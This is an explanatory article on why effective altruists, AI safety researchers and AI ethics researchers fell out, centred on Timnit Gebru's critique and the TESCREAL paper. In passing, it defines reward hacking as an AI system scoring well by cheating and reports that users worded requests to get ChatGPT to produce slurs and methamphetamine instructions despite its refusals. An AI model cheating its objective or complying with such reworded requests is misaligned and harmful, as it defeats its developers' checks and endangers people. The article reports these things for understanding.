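# Effective altruism and AI ethics researchers: why communication broke down, and whether adversarial collaborations and joint panels have helped

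## Effective altruism, AI safety and AI ethics: who the groups are

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It began around 2010, and its priorities include reducing risks from advanced AI. AI safety is research and advocacy on keeping AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliable and under human control. Many people in AI safety came to it through EA, and many others have no tie to EA. AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI does to people and societies, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power.

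People in both fields want AI constrained, but since about 2020 the two groups have often opposed each other in open letters, press essays and social media threads. Various people have tried to make the disagreement more constructive through joint papers, panels, shared conferences and an adversarial collaboration. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised this last term for a joint project in which people who disagree settle on a question and a method in advance, then publish the result together or under a neutral organiser. They often look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's mind on the larger matter.

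### How effective altruists came to worry about AI

The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from October 2026, traces the movement to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. He reasoned that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, because distance makes no moral difference. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to measure what charities achieve, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement focused first on global poverty, and its other two big causes are now factory-farmed animals and global catastrophes.

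AI became a concern within effective altruism through two ideas, existential risk and longtermism. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, unrecoverable collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Effective altruists tend to compare causes by expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. For example, a hypothetical one-in-a-thousand chance of something killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and the number is vastly larger if it includes everyone who would then never be born. On this reasoning, a small chance of catastrophe can outrank a certain but smaller harm.

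In practice the method is looser than that. Coefficient Giving (2025), the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness (how little money others already give) and tractability. But it says that formal calculation helps less when the goal is something like a lower probability of global catastrophe, and that it then relies more on qualitative comparison. People can also worry about AI without accepting longtermism. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, still thinks the longtermist argument is valid but is no longer enthusiastic about using it in public. He reasons that if AI might kill people now alive within years, there is no need to appeal to distant generations. Häggström is a mathematician who places himself on the safety side, and his essay reflects that side's perspective.

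### AI safety: founders, money and community

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and has warned for two decades that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the best-known thought experiment in 2003, in which a machine makes paperclips at humanity's expense, and published a widely read book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, most academics regarded this work as fringe until recently.

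A paper of 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into an engineering agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems:

- negative side effects: a system does damage on the way to its goal
- reward hacking: it scores well by cheating
- scalable oversight: people must supervise work too large or complex for them to check in full
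- safe exploration: it must learn by trial without making disastrous trials
- robustness to distributional shift: it must stay reliable in conditions unlike those of its training

None of the five requires superintelligence, though Roytburg and Miller link several of them to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenarios. An engineer could work on any of them without having a view on extinction.

By its own account, Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted" the field from 2015, and it is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that warns its figures are often best guesses, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026; the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million in 2025. Totals depend on what is counted.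 Transformer found just over $205 million from Coefficient since January 2024 for groups "navigating transformative AI". Among smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, as *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports, and many people and projects got their first funding from it.

Some of the same money went to AI companies. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the couple's foundation gave OpenAI's non-profit $30 million in 2017, and that Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. The couple moved the Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest. Money may now flow the other way. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which is worth $112 billion at the IPO price,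 according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. How much of it will reach AI safety is unknown. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, have distanced themselves from EA, but Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that the movement will have an outsized influence on where staff donations go.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), is the fullest outside study of how grants and ideas became a community. Ahmed and colleagues call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and examine four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. To show how these connect, they imagine a computer science student who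 joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on AI risk, takes a job building language models at an AI company, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The community shapes each of these choices. They also note that in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to EA and longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. The community continued after FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved.

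Ahmed's study is critical, and it appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue that also carried an attack on EA by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes much the same thing from the inside. EA-aligned donors pay for much of the training of new researchers, including MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with mentors and whose applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. Funders, researchers and company staff work in the same few buildings, and are often friends or partners. Since the accounts in a hostile journal issue and a friendly outlet match this closely, the description is probably right, though it doesn't necessarily discredit the community's conclusions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes a narrower worry from Ahmed's study,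 that a close network relying on trust and reputation may become a monoculture, and proposes disclosure rules so that outsiders can check the network's claims.

### AI ethics: from biased systems to corporate power

AI ethics developed around systems already in use. *Gender Shades* (2018), a well-known early study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis programs and found that they misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020, later attacked EA. Other researchers in the field came from civil rights work on policing, lending and hiring, or from science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

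Roytburg and Miller sort AI ethics research into three strands. Fairness researchers look for bias in data and models. Accountability researchers study who is responsible, legally and within institutions, when an automated decision hurts someone. Transparency researchers try to make such decisions understandable to the people they affect. The remedies include regulation and giving affected people a part in design, as well as changes to code. Much of this research is published at two conferences founded in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, counted 1,770 papers from the two conferences by July 2025.

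The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, shows how political the field can be. Its *Artificial Power* is written for people fighting "corporate consolidation, economic injustice, tech oligarchy, and rising authoritarianism", and also says that the technology often fails to do what it is meant to do. Yet *Activism by the AI Community*, an overview from January 2020, listed both this institute and Russell's centre under the heading "Ethics and safety", as the work of one community.

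### Where the two talk past each other

The groups disagree first about evidence. Ethics researchers have mostly started from documented harms, while safety researchers try to anticipate harms that have not happened yet. Critics in AI ethics therefore object when safety researchers assign a probability to catastrophe without data to support it. Safety researchers reply that these critics dismiss the risk without sound arguments. It is hard to see how either side could satisfy the other. A record of past harms cannot include human extinction, and a skeptic who rejects the probability has no reason to accept an estimate of expected harm calculated from it.

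Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, suspect that different estimates of the probability of uncontrollable AI are close to the root of the dispute. People on the safety side generally expect that developers will eventually be able to build agents nobody can control. According to the paper, people on the ethics side thought this was negligibly likely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Which view is true greatly affects how urgent the matter looks, and even whether someone who talks about rogue AI seems to be doing so in good faith.

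The two groups also hold different values, and would even if they agreed on the odds. Bristow and colleagues describe safety research as mainly utilitarian, seeking to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. They find that ethics research is concerned with equality and with giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Roytburg and Miller describe the difference as one between control and justice. If a system causes harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to see old inequalities reproduced at scale and to ask whose interests the objective served.

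AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather much of their safety collection from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Much new work appears as preprints or on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky, so an outsider looking for the field's best arguments may end up reading a blog. The usual defence is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months of conference review is like three years elsewhere. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoided the usual venues, he heard less flattering reasons, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Ethics work draws complaints too. Roytburg and Miller report that engineers find calls for "justice"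 or "inclusivity" too vague to build into a model. The two groups seldom write together, and over 80% of the collaborations in Roytburg and Miller's sample stayed within one field.

Money and politics add to the suspicion between the groups. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint from AI ethics that existential risk draws away funding and attention, and note that some in AI safety deny this imbalance exists. Häggström associates many AI ethicists with the social justice movement and suggests this makes it hard for them to grasp a danger that strikes everyone equally hard, though he calls this the most speculative part of his essay. EA values impartiality and sometimes rule by experts, which conflicts with the views of people who see AI as a struggle over corporate power. Many in the Trump administration also accuse EA of feeding exaggerated fears about AI, so this conflict does not place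 EA on the political right.

### One chatbot, two readings

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It had trained the model to refuse requests for racist slurs or instructions for making methamphetamine, but within two weeks users had learned to word their requests so that it produced both.

AI ethics researchers regard the slurs as a harm in themselves. They ask what the company put into the training data, whom the slurs insult, and who is answerable for releasing the product in that state. AI safety researchers see in the same transcripts a developer that tried and failed to make its system refuse. That failure concerns them more than the slurs do, because the same weakness in a far more capable system could be catastrophic.

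The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes with approval, concluded that the two groups should join forces at once, since "the world's leading AI companies do not know how to control their AIs". He is right that the groups share an interest, but he describes the problem as a safety researcher would. A company with perfect control over its chatbot could still use it to screen job applicants unfairly or to watch its workers, and ethics researchers would object just as much.

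### Why the labels mislead

Bristow and colleagues set out the two camps as stereotypes, in order to take them apart. They object to nearly every word in common use:

- "Short term" suggests that bias and inequality will soon pass, and can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted.
- "Long term" flatters its users as farsighted and may be false, since loss of control could do serious harm within a decade. Häggström wants to drop the term too: forecasts of transformative AI ran to decades in 2020 and often to single-digit years by 2024.
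- "Ethics" is odd as a name for one side when EA and longtermism are themselves positions in moral philosophy.
- "Safety", if it refers only to extinction, implies that discrimination by a police system is no safety matter for the person it affects.

In AI safety, "existential" usually refers to threats to humanity as a whole, while some in AI ethics apply it to threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

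In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition of the field, that a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. By that definition, an audit of a biased hiring program is AI safety research. But they find that the definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field.

The stereotypes also hide agreement. Bristow and colleagues find that people on both sides distrust technology companies' commitment to responsibility and support many of the same policies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, working from titles and abstracts, found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The second finding is firmer because Bristow and colleagues relied heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts. Those sources are good evidence that the caricatures circulate,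 but they don't reliably show how many researchers resemble them.

Many people fit neither camp. The investor Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen worry more that caution will hold AI back, and Häggström treats their position as a third camp. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that help people defend themselves. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the social scientist Alondra Nelson adopted the word "safety" and asked who sets its terms. Bristow and colleagues include them among the people building a "sociotechnical" kind of AI safety, which studies institutions as well as models. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously, has criticised others in AI safety for dismissing lesser harms and for treating safety as a purely technical problem.

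## Timnit Gebru's case against effective altruism, 2020 to 2026

Unlike Critch, Timnit Gebru criticises AI safety without sharing its main worry, and she has become the best-known critic of effective altruism within AI ethics. Born in Ethiopia to Eritrean parents, she studied electrical engineering at Stanford, moved into computer vision and in 2017 co-founded Black in AI, a group that promotes Black employment and leadership in the field. Her early arguments against EA concern money and control over research, and much of the evidence for them is solid. She later traced the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics, a claim that is much harder to establish.

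### The dispute at Google

In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's ethical AI team. With the linguist Emily Bender and others, they wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict likely sequences of words. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. The paper warned that training such models takes a great deal of energy, that their datasets are too large for anyone to inspect properly, and that the models repeat the prejudices in that data. According to Time's summary of the argument, these biases resulted from companies' choice to put speed before safety.

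The Right Livelihood foundation, which gave Gebru its award in 2026, says Google asked her to retract the paper or remove her name, and that she refused to do so without certain guarantees (BOL News, *Pakistani human rights lawyer wins ‘Alternative Nobel’ award*, 2026). She left in December 2020; she says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. The accounts differ partly because Google treated the conditions she had set for staying as a resignation. More than a thousand employees accused the company of discrimination and demanded an explanation, according to taz's *Alternativer Nobelpreis*. Google declined to comment when MIT Technology Review (2020) interviewed Gebru two weeks after she left, and it dismissed Mitchell the following February.

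Whichever version is right, Google had hired people to study the harm its products might do, then tried to take a researcher's name off a paper about that harm. AI ethics researchers had reason to think safety teams could face similar pressure, since AI companies employ many of the people who look for dangers in their models and can influence what they publish. The case explains why an outsider would want to know who can block publication, though one disputed case doesn't show that company-funded research is untrustworthy. Gebru left the industry and in late 2021 founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI from the perspective of the places and people most likely to suffer its harms (Fortune, 2022).

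She had disliked the people behind AI safety for much longer. When Sam Altman announced OpenAI in 2015, she wrote an angry open letter about egocentric billionaires pouring money into godlike AI, according to 24.hu's *Minden szupi, szuper* (2026). At a 2023 event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that someone had first explained EA to her more than ten years earlier, and that the idea of using data to give money away efficiently put her off at once. She thought it made helping abstract and cut it off from the people around the giver.

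Later an acquaintance came back from an EA conference where the investor Peter Thiel had used his keynote to tell the audience to work on AI. The acquaintance justified this by the expected value of preventing extinction, however unlikely. Gebru found this ridiculous but could ignore it at the time. By 2023, she said, some of the largest AI companies had EA funding, and the recipients of EA money were preventing her from doing her job.

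### Two camps in August 2022

Kelsey Piper (2022) explained the split to general readers in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published on 10 August 2022 in a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. Her example of an ethics problem was a system that refuses a woman the credit limit it would grant a man with the same qualifications. She described the other camp as working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

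Piper reported that the camps "sometimes stridently dislike each other", and gave each side's complaint. Ethics researchers complained that alignment researchers obsessed over problems that might never arise and often did not know what the ethics teams worked on. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and former policy director of OpenAI, largely agreed. He had written that weekend that some people in long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms. Clark was criticising his own side, so his remark is better evidence than the same words from an opponent. But he wrote about "some people" in policy work, not the whole of AI safety.

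Many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at large AI companies as public relations that let a company avoid embarrassment without changing what it built. Gebru's exit from Google, if anything, supports this suspicion, since the company had kept an ethics team and then clashed with it over an unwelcome paper. Piper cited surveys in which most AI ethics experts also did not expect the top companies to start putting moral and social concerns first. So both camps thought companies could not be relied on, but each directed this distrust mainly at the other camp's researchers.

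### FTX and the Wired essay

Three months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he had gone into finance to make a fortune and give it away. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. EA had grown steadily until 2022, and the collapse damaged it badly, according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

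Some critics took the fraud as a sign of what the philosophy permits. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in The New Republic, charges that EA gives very rich people a moral excuse for getting richer, and that Bankman-Fried admitted as much to a journalist after the bankruptcy. Ozy Brennan replies in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for a magazine close to the movement, that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains some people who do evil. This is a fair answer to the charge that EA recommends fraud, but it doesn't address a more ordinary reason for distrust, which is that AI safety had come to depend on a few very rich donors, and the people affected by AI had no say in choosing them.

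Gebru focused on that dependence in her Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, published on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She criticized the effort to build a "beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. She compared it to creating "a benevolent god rather than a devil".

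Gebru began with the donors, naming Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried as billionaires who had committed large sums to preventing an AGI catastrophe. That is mostly true, but her label for them, "the billionaire EA class", oversimplifies. The New Republic places Moskovitz and Tallinn firmly in EA and finds that Musk's and Thiel's giving fits the philosophy less well, though both have praised and funded parts of the movement and spoken at EA conferences.

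Gebru pointed out that Musk and Thiel were among OpenAI's founding backers, and that Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Later reporting supports her main point. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) says that EA donors financed Anthropic's founding and that many of its co-founders have ties to EA. The Standard confirms that Bankman-Fried invested early in Anthropic, and that Musk helped create OpenAI to guard against the threat he saw in AI. Gebru also described how EA recruits through grants for campus groups, classes on AI safety at universities such as Stanford, and a workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, that offered $100,000 in best-paper awards with FTX money. Ahmed's study and Transformer's reporting later described much the same system.

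Gebru then moved from fact to interpretation, arguing that EA's money drives AI research and has started a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Her best evidence is OpenAI, whose release of GPT-3 in 2020 set off a competition to build ever larger language models. Anyone who fears AGI should be troubled if people with the same fear founded a company that sped up its arrival.

Her other examples are weaker. Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, its science model, after three days because researchers got it to write papers on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, called OpenAI's limits on sharing realistic faces "paternalistic", and OpenAI then dropped the limits. Gebru doesn't link either company to EA. Commercial competition explains both cases at least as well as EA does, and in the second case a competitor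 was attacking a safety measure.

The Wired essay drew few replies on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The member who reposted it there asked for help with a database of misinformation about EA, but didn't point to a false statement in the essay. Another said the database would be a waste of time and dismissed critical articles of this kind without discussing Gebru's argument. Only one commenter discussed it, accepting that existing AI harms marginalised communities but disputing the inference that, because investors in AI also fund safety research, the research must serve their financial interests.

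The commenter was right to look for the weak point there, but Gebru's claim doesn't require donors to want a profit. She wrote that research priorities follow the funding, and this can happen simply because researchers go where there are jobs and grants. Coefficient Giving says it jumpstarted AI safety, which fits her description. Her claim therefore holds fairly well for AI safety, but it is doubtful for AI in general, since most of the money in AI is commercial. The commenter, though an effective altruist, was remarkably close to Gebru on policy. They suggested that the best way to refute her would be to work on the harms she lists, including carbon emissions, exploited data workers and concentrated power, and added that they would not miss language models if companies withdrew them from public use.

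The essay ends by discussing people who are left out of decisions about what to build. Gebru's model of a better approach is Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built language technology to revive te reo Māori and wrote a data licence to ensure that Māori benefit first from their own data. Effective altruists might reply that they leave nobody out because they count everyone's interests equally, but a donor can do that without giving people any part in those decisions.

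William MacAskill defends the movement more generally. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he said that its basic ideas are uncontroversial and that people confuse them with more controversial ones such as utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. This defence works against critics who know EA only through its strangest conclusions, but not against Gebru, who objected to the basic idea when she first heard it.

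### The TESCREAL paper, premise by premise

Gebru made a more ambitious argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who spent years in the longtermist movement and then turned against it. They attributed the widespread desire to build AGI to a "bundle" of seven ideologies, which they called TESCREAL. They coined the acronym in 2023, according to DAIR's *TESCREAL*. First Monday published their paper in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence*.

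Gebru and Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL for convenience. Torres told the Truthdig audience that they could hardly mention Nick Bostrom without stopping to explain his ties to several movements. Bostrom was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement and had helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The table follows Globaia's simplified guide to the paper.

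| Ideology | Core idea | People and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Humans should use technology to transcend their bodies and minds | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, through technology and free markets | Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass humans and transform history | Ray Kurzweil's bestseller appeared in 2005 |
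| Cosmism | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord, from the late 2010s |

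According to Anuja Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read texts by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, used investigative reporting to trace the money between organisations, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

They start from the premise that the seven movements belong together because they grew out of one another, many people belong to several of them, and their members expect AI to bring either paradise or extinction. On this view, the people who want to accelerate AI and the people who fear it are closely related. Torres said that both imagine humans becoming digital and colonising space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone.

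Gebru and Torres's most serious premise is that the pursuit of AGI descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity's inherited traits. They divide eugenics into two waves. In the first, which began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, eugenicists tried to make people with "desirable" traits have more children and others fewer. The second began when genetic engineering and similar technologies made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. Huxley, who promoted it, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and modern transhumanists took up his aim of transcending the human species. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had expected a loose connection between eugenics and AGI and was surprised to find a direct one. Goertzel, a co-author of the first book on AGI, wanted to create a "transhuman AGI"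 that would succeed humanity.

Gebru and Torres then charge that the prejudices of the first wave are still pervasive in these communities. Globaia lists much of their evidence:

- On the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence.
- Bostrom included "dysgenic pressures" in a 2002 list of existential risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than others. (He judged evolution too slow for this to matter much.)
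- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric called PELTIV for scoring people's likely value to its aims. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points.

Torres added that leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ. Torres also pointed out that Peter Singer had endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies in a 1980s book.

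In the remaining premises, as Jaiswal presents them, Gebru and Torres count Musk, Thiel, Altman, Moskovitz, Marc Andreessen and others as adherents of these ideologies or of their techno-utopian vision, and argue that tens of billions of dollars from such people have driven the race to AGI. They say the race produces huge models that consume resources and harm marginalised groups most. It also produces talk of AI as if it were a person, which they say hides the companies responsible for it. And they argue that a company can call itself a safety organisation by saying it is protecting humanity from AGI, while it sells unsafe products.

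Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument. They say that engineers test a product against its intended use, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, but no set of tests will cover every use, and many AI safety researchers share this worry. The engineering argument does not depend on any claim about eugenics. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres and objects to the goal of AGI mainly on scientific and democratic grounds, arguing that it makes it harder to say what good AI research is and who should decide its aims.

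### The Bostrom email

Gebru and Torres got their starkest piece of evidence while they were working on these ideas. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the mid-1990s, along with the email itself. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that he had written that Black people are less intelligent than white people, said he liked that sentence and thought it was true, and used a racial slur. Torres, who was then writing a series on longtermism and eugenics, quoted Gebru's view that longtermism is "rooted in eugenics" in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* and said that this view did not go far enough.

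The apology caused a second argument. In it, Bostrom wrote that he had no particular interest in whether genes contribute to group differences in cognitive ability, and would leave the question to people with more relevant knowledge. An EA Forum member thought the letter read like damage control and feared that Bostrom might still hold the views to some degree (*Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email*). The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2023), which works on the same kinds of risk as Bostrom, called the idea of a genetic basis for racial differences in intelligence harmful and scientifically dubious, and said people should not entertain it except to push back. Oxford University investigated, and in August 2023 it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere (Bostrom, 2023).

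The Centre for Effective Altruism had meanwhile condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph statement, which began with the claim that EA rests on the belief that all people count equally. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in a comment that this was not a core belief of EA. He noted that common measures of health benefit give more weight to the young than to the old. Others answered that he had misread the sentence, and that it meant only that one person's well-being matters as much as another's. Habryka said he also thought people were worth basically the same, but his reason was that human minds differ so little. He said no core principle of EA would rule out giving more or less weight to someone with a very different mind.

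A senior member of the Centre later apologised for the form of the statement. The Centre had drafted it as a quotation for journalists, and posting it to the community was a mistake. Trust was also low inside the movement. Some members had complained that the statement publicly abandoned a founding figure, and one connected this to the aftermath of FTX, when people had leaked internal messages to reporters.

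Bostrom's email and the other messages from the list show that some early transhumanists discussed race in this way. The email reveals little about EA, which did not yet exist. The reactions from effective altruists are more relevant, and they were mixed. The movement's central organisation condemned the email within days. But a critic who fears that EA ranks people by intelligence would not find Habryka's reply reassuring, because he makes people's equal worth depend on a fact about minds. Several effective altruists in the same discussion rejected that view.

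### Does the bundle hold together?

Brennan wrote the fullest reply to the TESCREAL idea, directed mostly at Torres, who has published far more on it than Gebru. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the seven ideas as believing all of them. An effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI and reject transhumanism. Shared offices and overlapping membership show that people met and probably influenced each other, but not that someone who pays for malaria nets wants posthuman descendants.

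The history of EA supports Brennan here. Effective altruists usually begin from Singer's drowning child argument, which does not draw on Huxley. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the "REAL" half of the acronym need not involve transhumanism, and that all seven ideologies share the wish to maximise some kind of utility. But maximising utility is a much more common idea than eugenics and has a different history, so sharing that wish does not show that EA descends from eugenics.

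Gebru and Torres have a partial answer. Their claim is about what drives the race to build AGI, and they accept that not everyone working on it holds these views and that many don't realise how close their own views are. Brennan concedes something similar, comparing the TESCREAL bundle to liberal democracy, which Republicans and Democrats both take for granted while agreeing on little else. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI is among the most important technologies for the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the acronym can help outsiders notice such assumptions.

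But if the bundle covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, it predicts very little about what its members will do. This was clear in the politics of 2026. Official Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", ABC Color reports. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, compared AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Thiel, whom Gebru lists as a donor, co-founded Palantir.

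Brennan says almost nothing about eugenics, although the paper's central claim is about it. The usual objection is that an idea's origin does not prove what its holders believe now. Transhumanists say they differ from the old eugenicists because they leave the choice to individuals, while Torres argues that this "liberal" eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. Even if Torres is right about transhumanism, that would not show that an AI company has eugenic aims. Goertzel's stated goal is good evidence of his own views, but by Gebru's own account he was not very influential in her part of the field. Microsoft was OpenAI's main funder, as Torres noted in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and it had obvious commercial reasons to pay for it.

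The crux is whether companies would be racing to build general-purpose AI if nobody had ever held these beliefs. OpenAI and Anthropic may well not have been founded without them, because worry about AGI was part of the reason for starting both. But profit seems enough to explain the hundreds of billions of dollars invested since.

### Gebru's position in late 2026

Gebru still holds the thesis. At a Data & Society event in 2025, she and Torres discussed a revival of eugenics in the technology industry. She also continues to describe an alternative, for example in the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, which appeared before the 2026 AI summit in India. In Common Dreams' *Women Fighting Authoritarianism and Corporate Power Honored With Right Livelihood Award* (2026), she says that "belief in human agency" keeps her going.

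Her emphasis has shifted from EA towards the companies and their owners. On 5 November 2026 Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, asked her how AI had come to dominate politics. She answered that "magical machine gods don't exist" and that billionaires had talked about existential risk ever since they got involved in AI. She placed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which she and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had opposed in a statement at the time, in the same tradition. In her view, the coded message is that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. In a CNN interview about four weeks later she extended the criticism to governments. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she argued that talk of future autonomous machines and rivalry with China draws attention away from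 algorithmic discrimination and corporate power, and that treating AI purely as a security matter takes decisions about it out of public debate.

She also told Duran that she had asked Musk in 2015 why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk. He replied that it would not kill every single human, whereas AI could. Brennan maintains that the dispute between longtermists and their critics is really about facts, above all how likely AI is to cause extinction. Musk's reply suggests that values are also involved, since the difference between killing everyone and killing very many people matters most to a longtermist.

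Gebru's newer explanation is in tension with her older one. The TESCREAL paper describes the builders of AGI as believers, driven by an ideology they may not recognise. In the Duran interview, she describes them mostly as salesmen, who talk up the danger because OpenAI and Anthropic want defence contracts and are preparing to sell shares. Both explanations can be true, as Duran suggested to her, and neither settles whether the systems are dangerous, since a self-interested warning may still be correct. She added that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares. She therefore sees self-interest both in warnings that attract investors and in warnings that keep them waiting, and it is hard to think of anything a company could say about the risk that she would accept as sincere.

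## The 2023 pause letter and the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms

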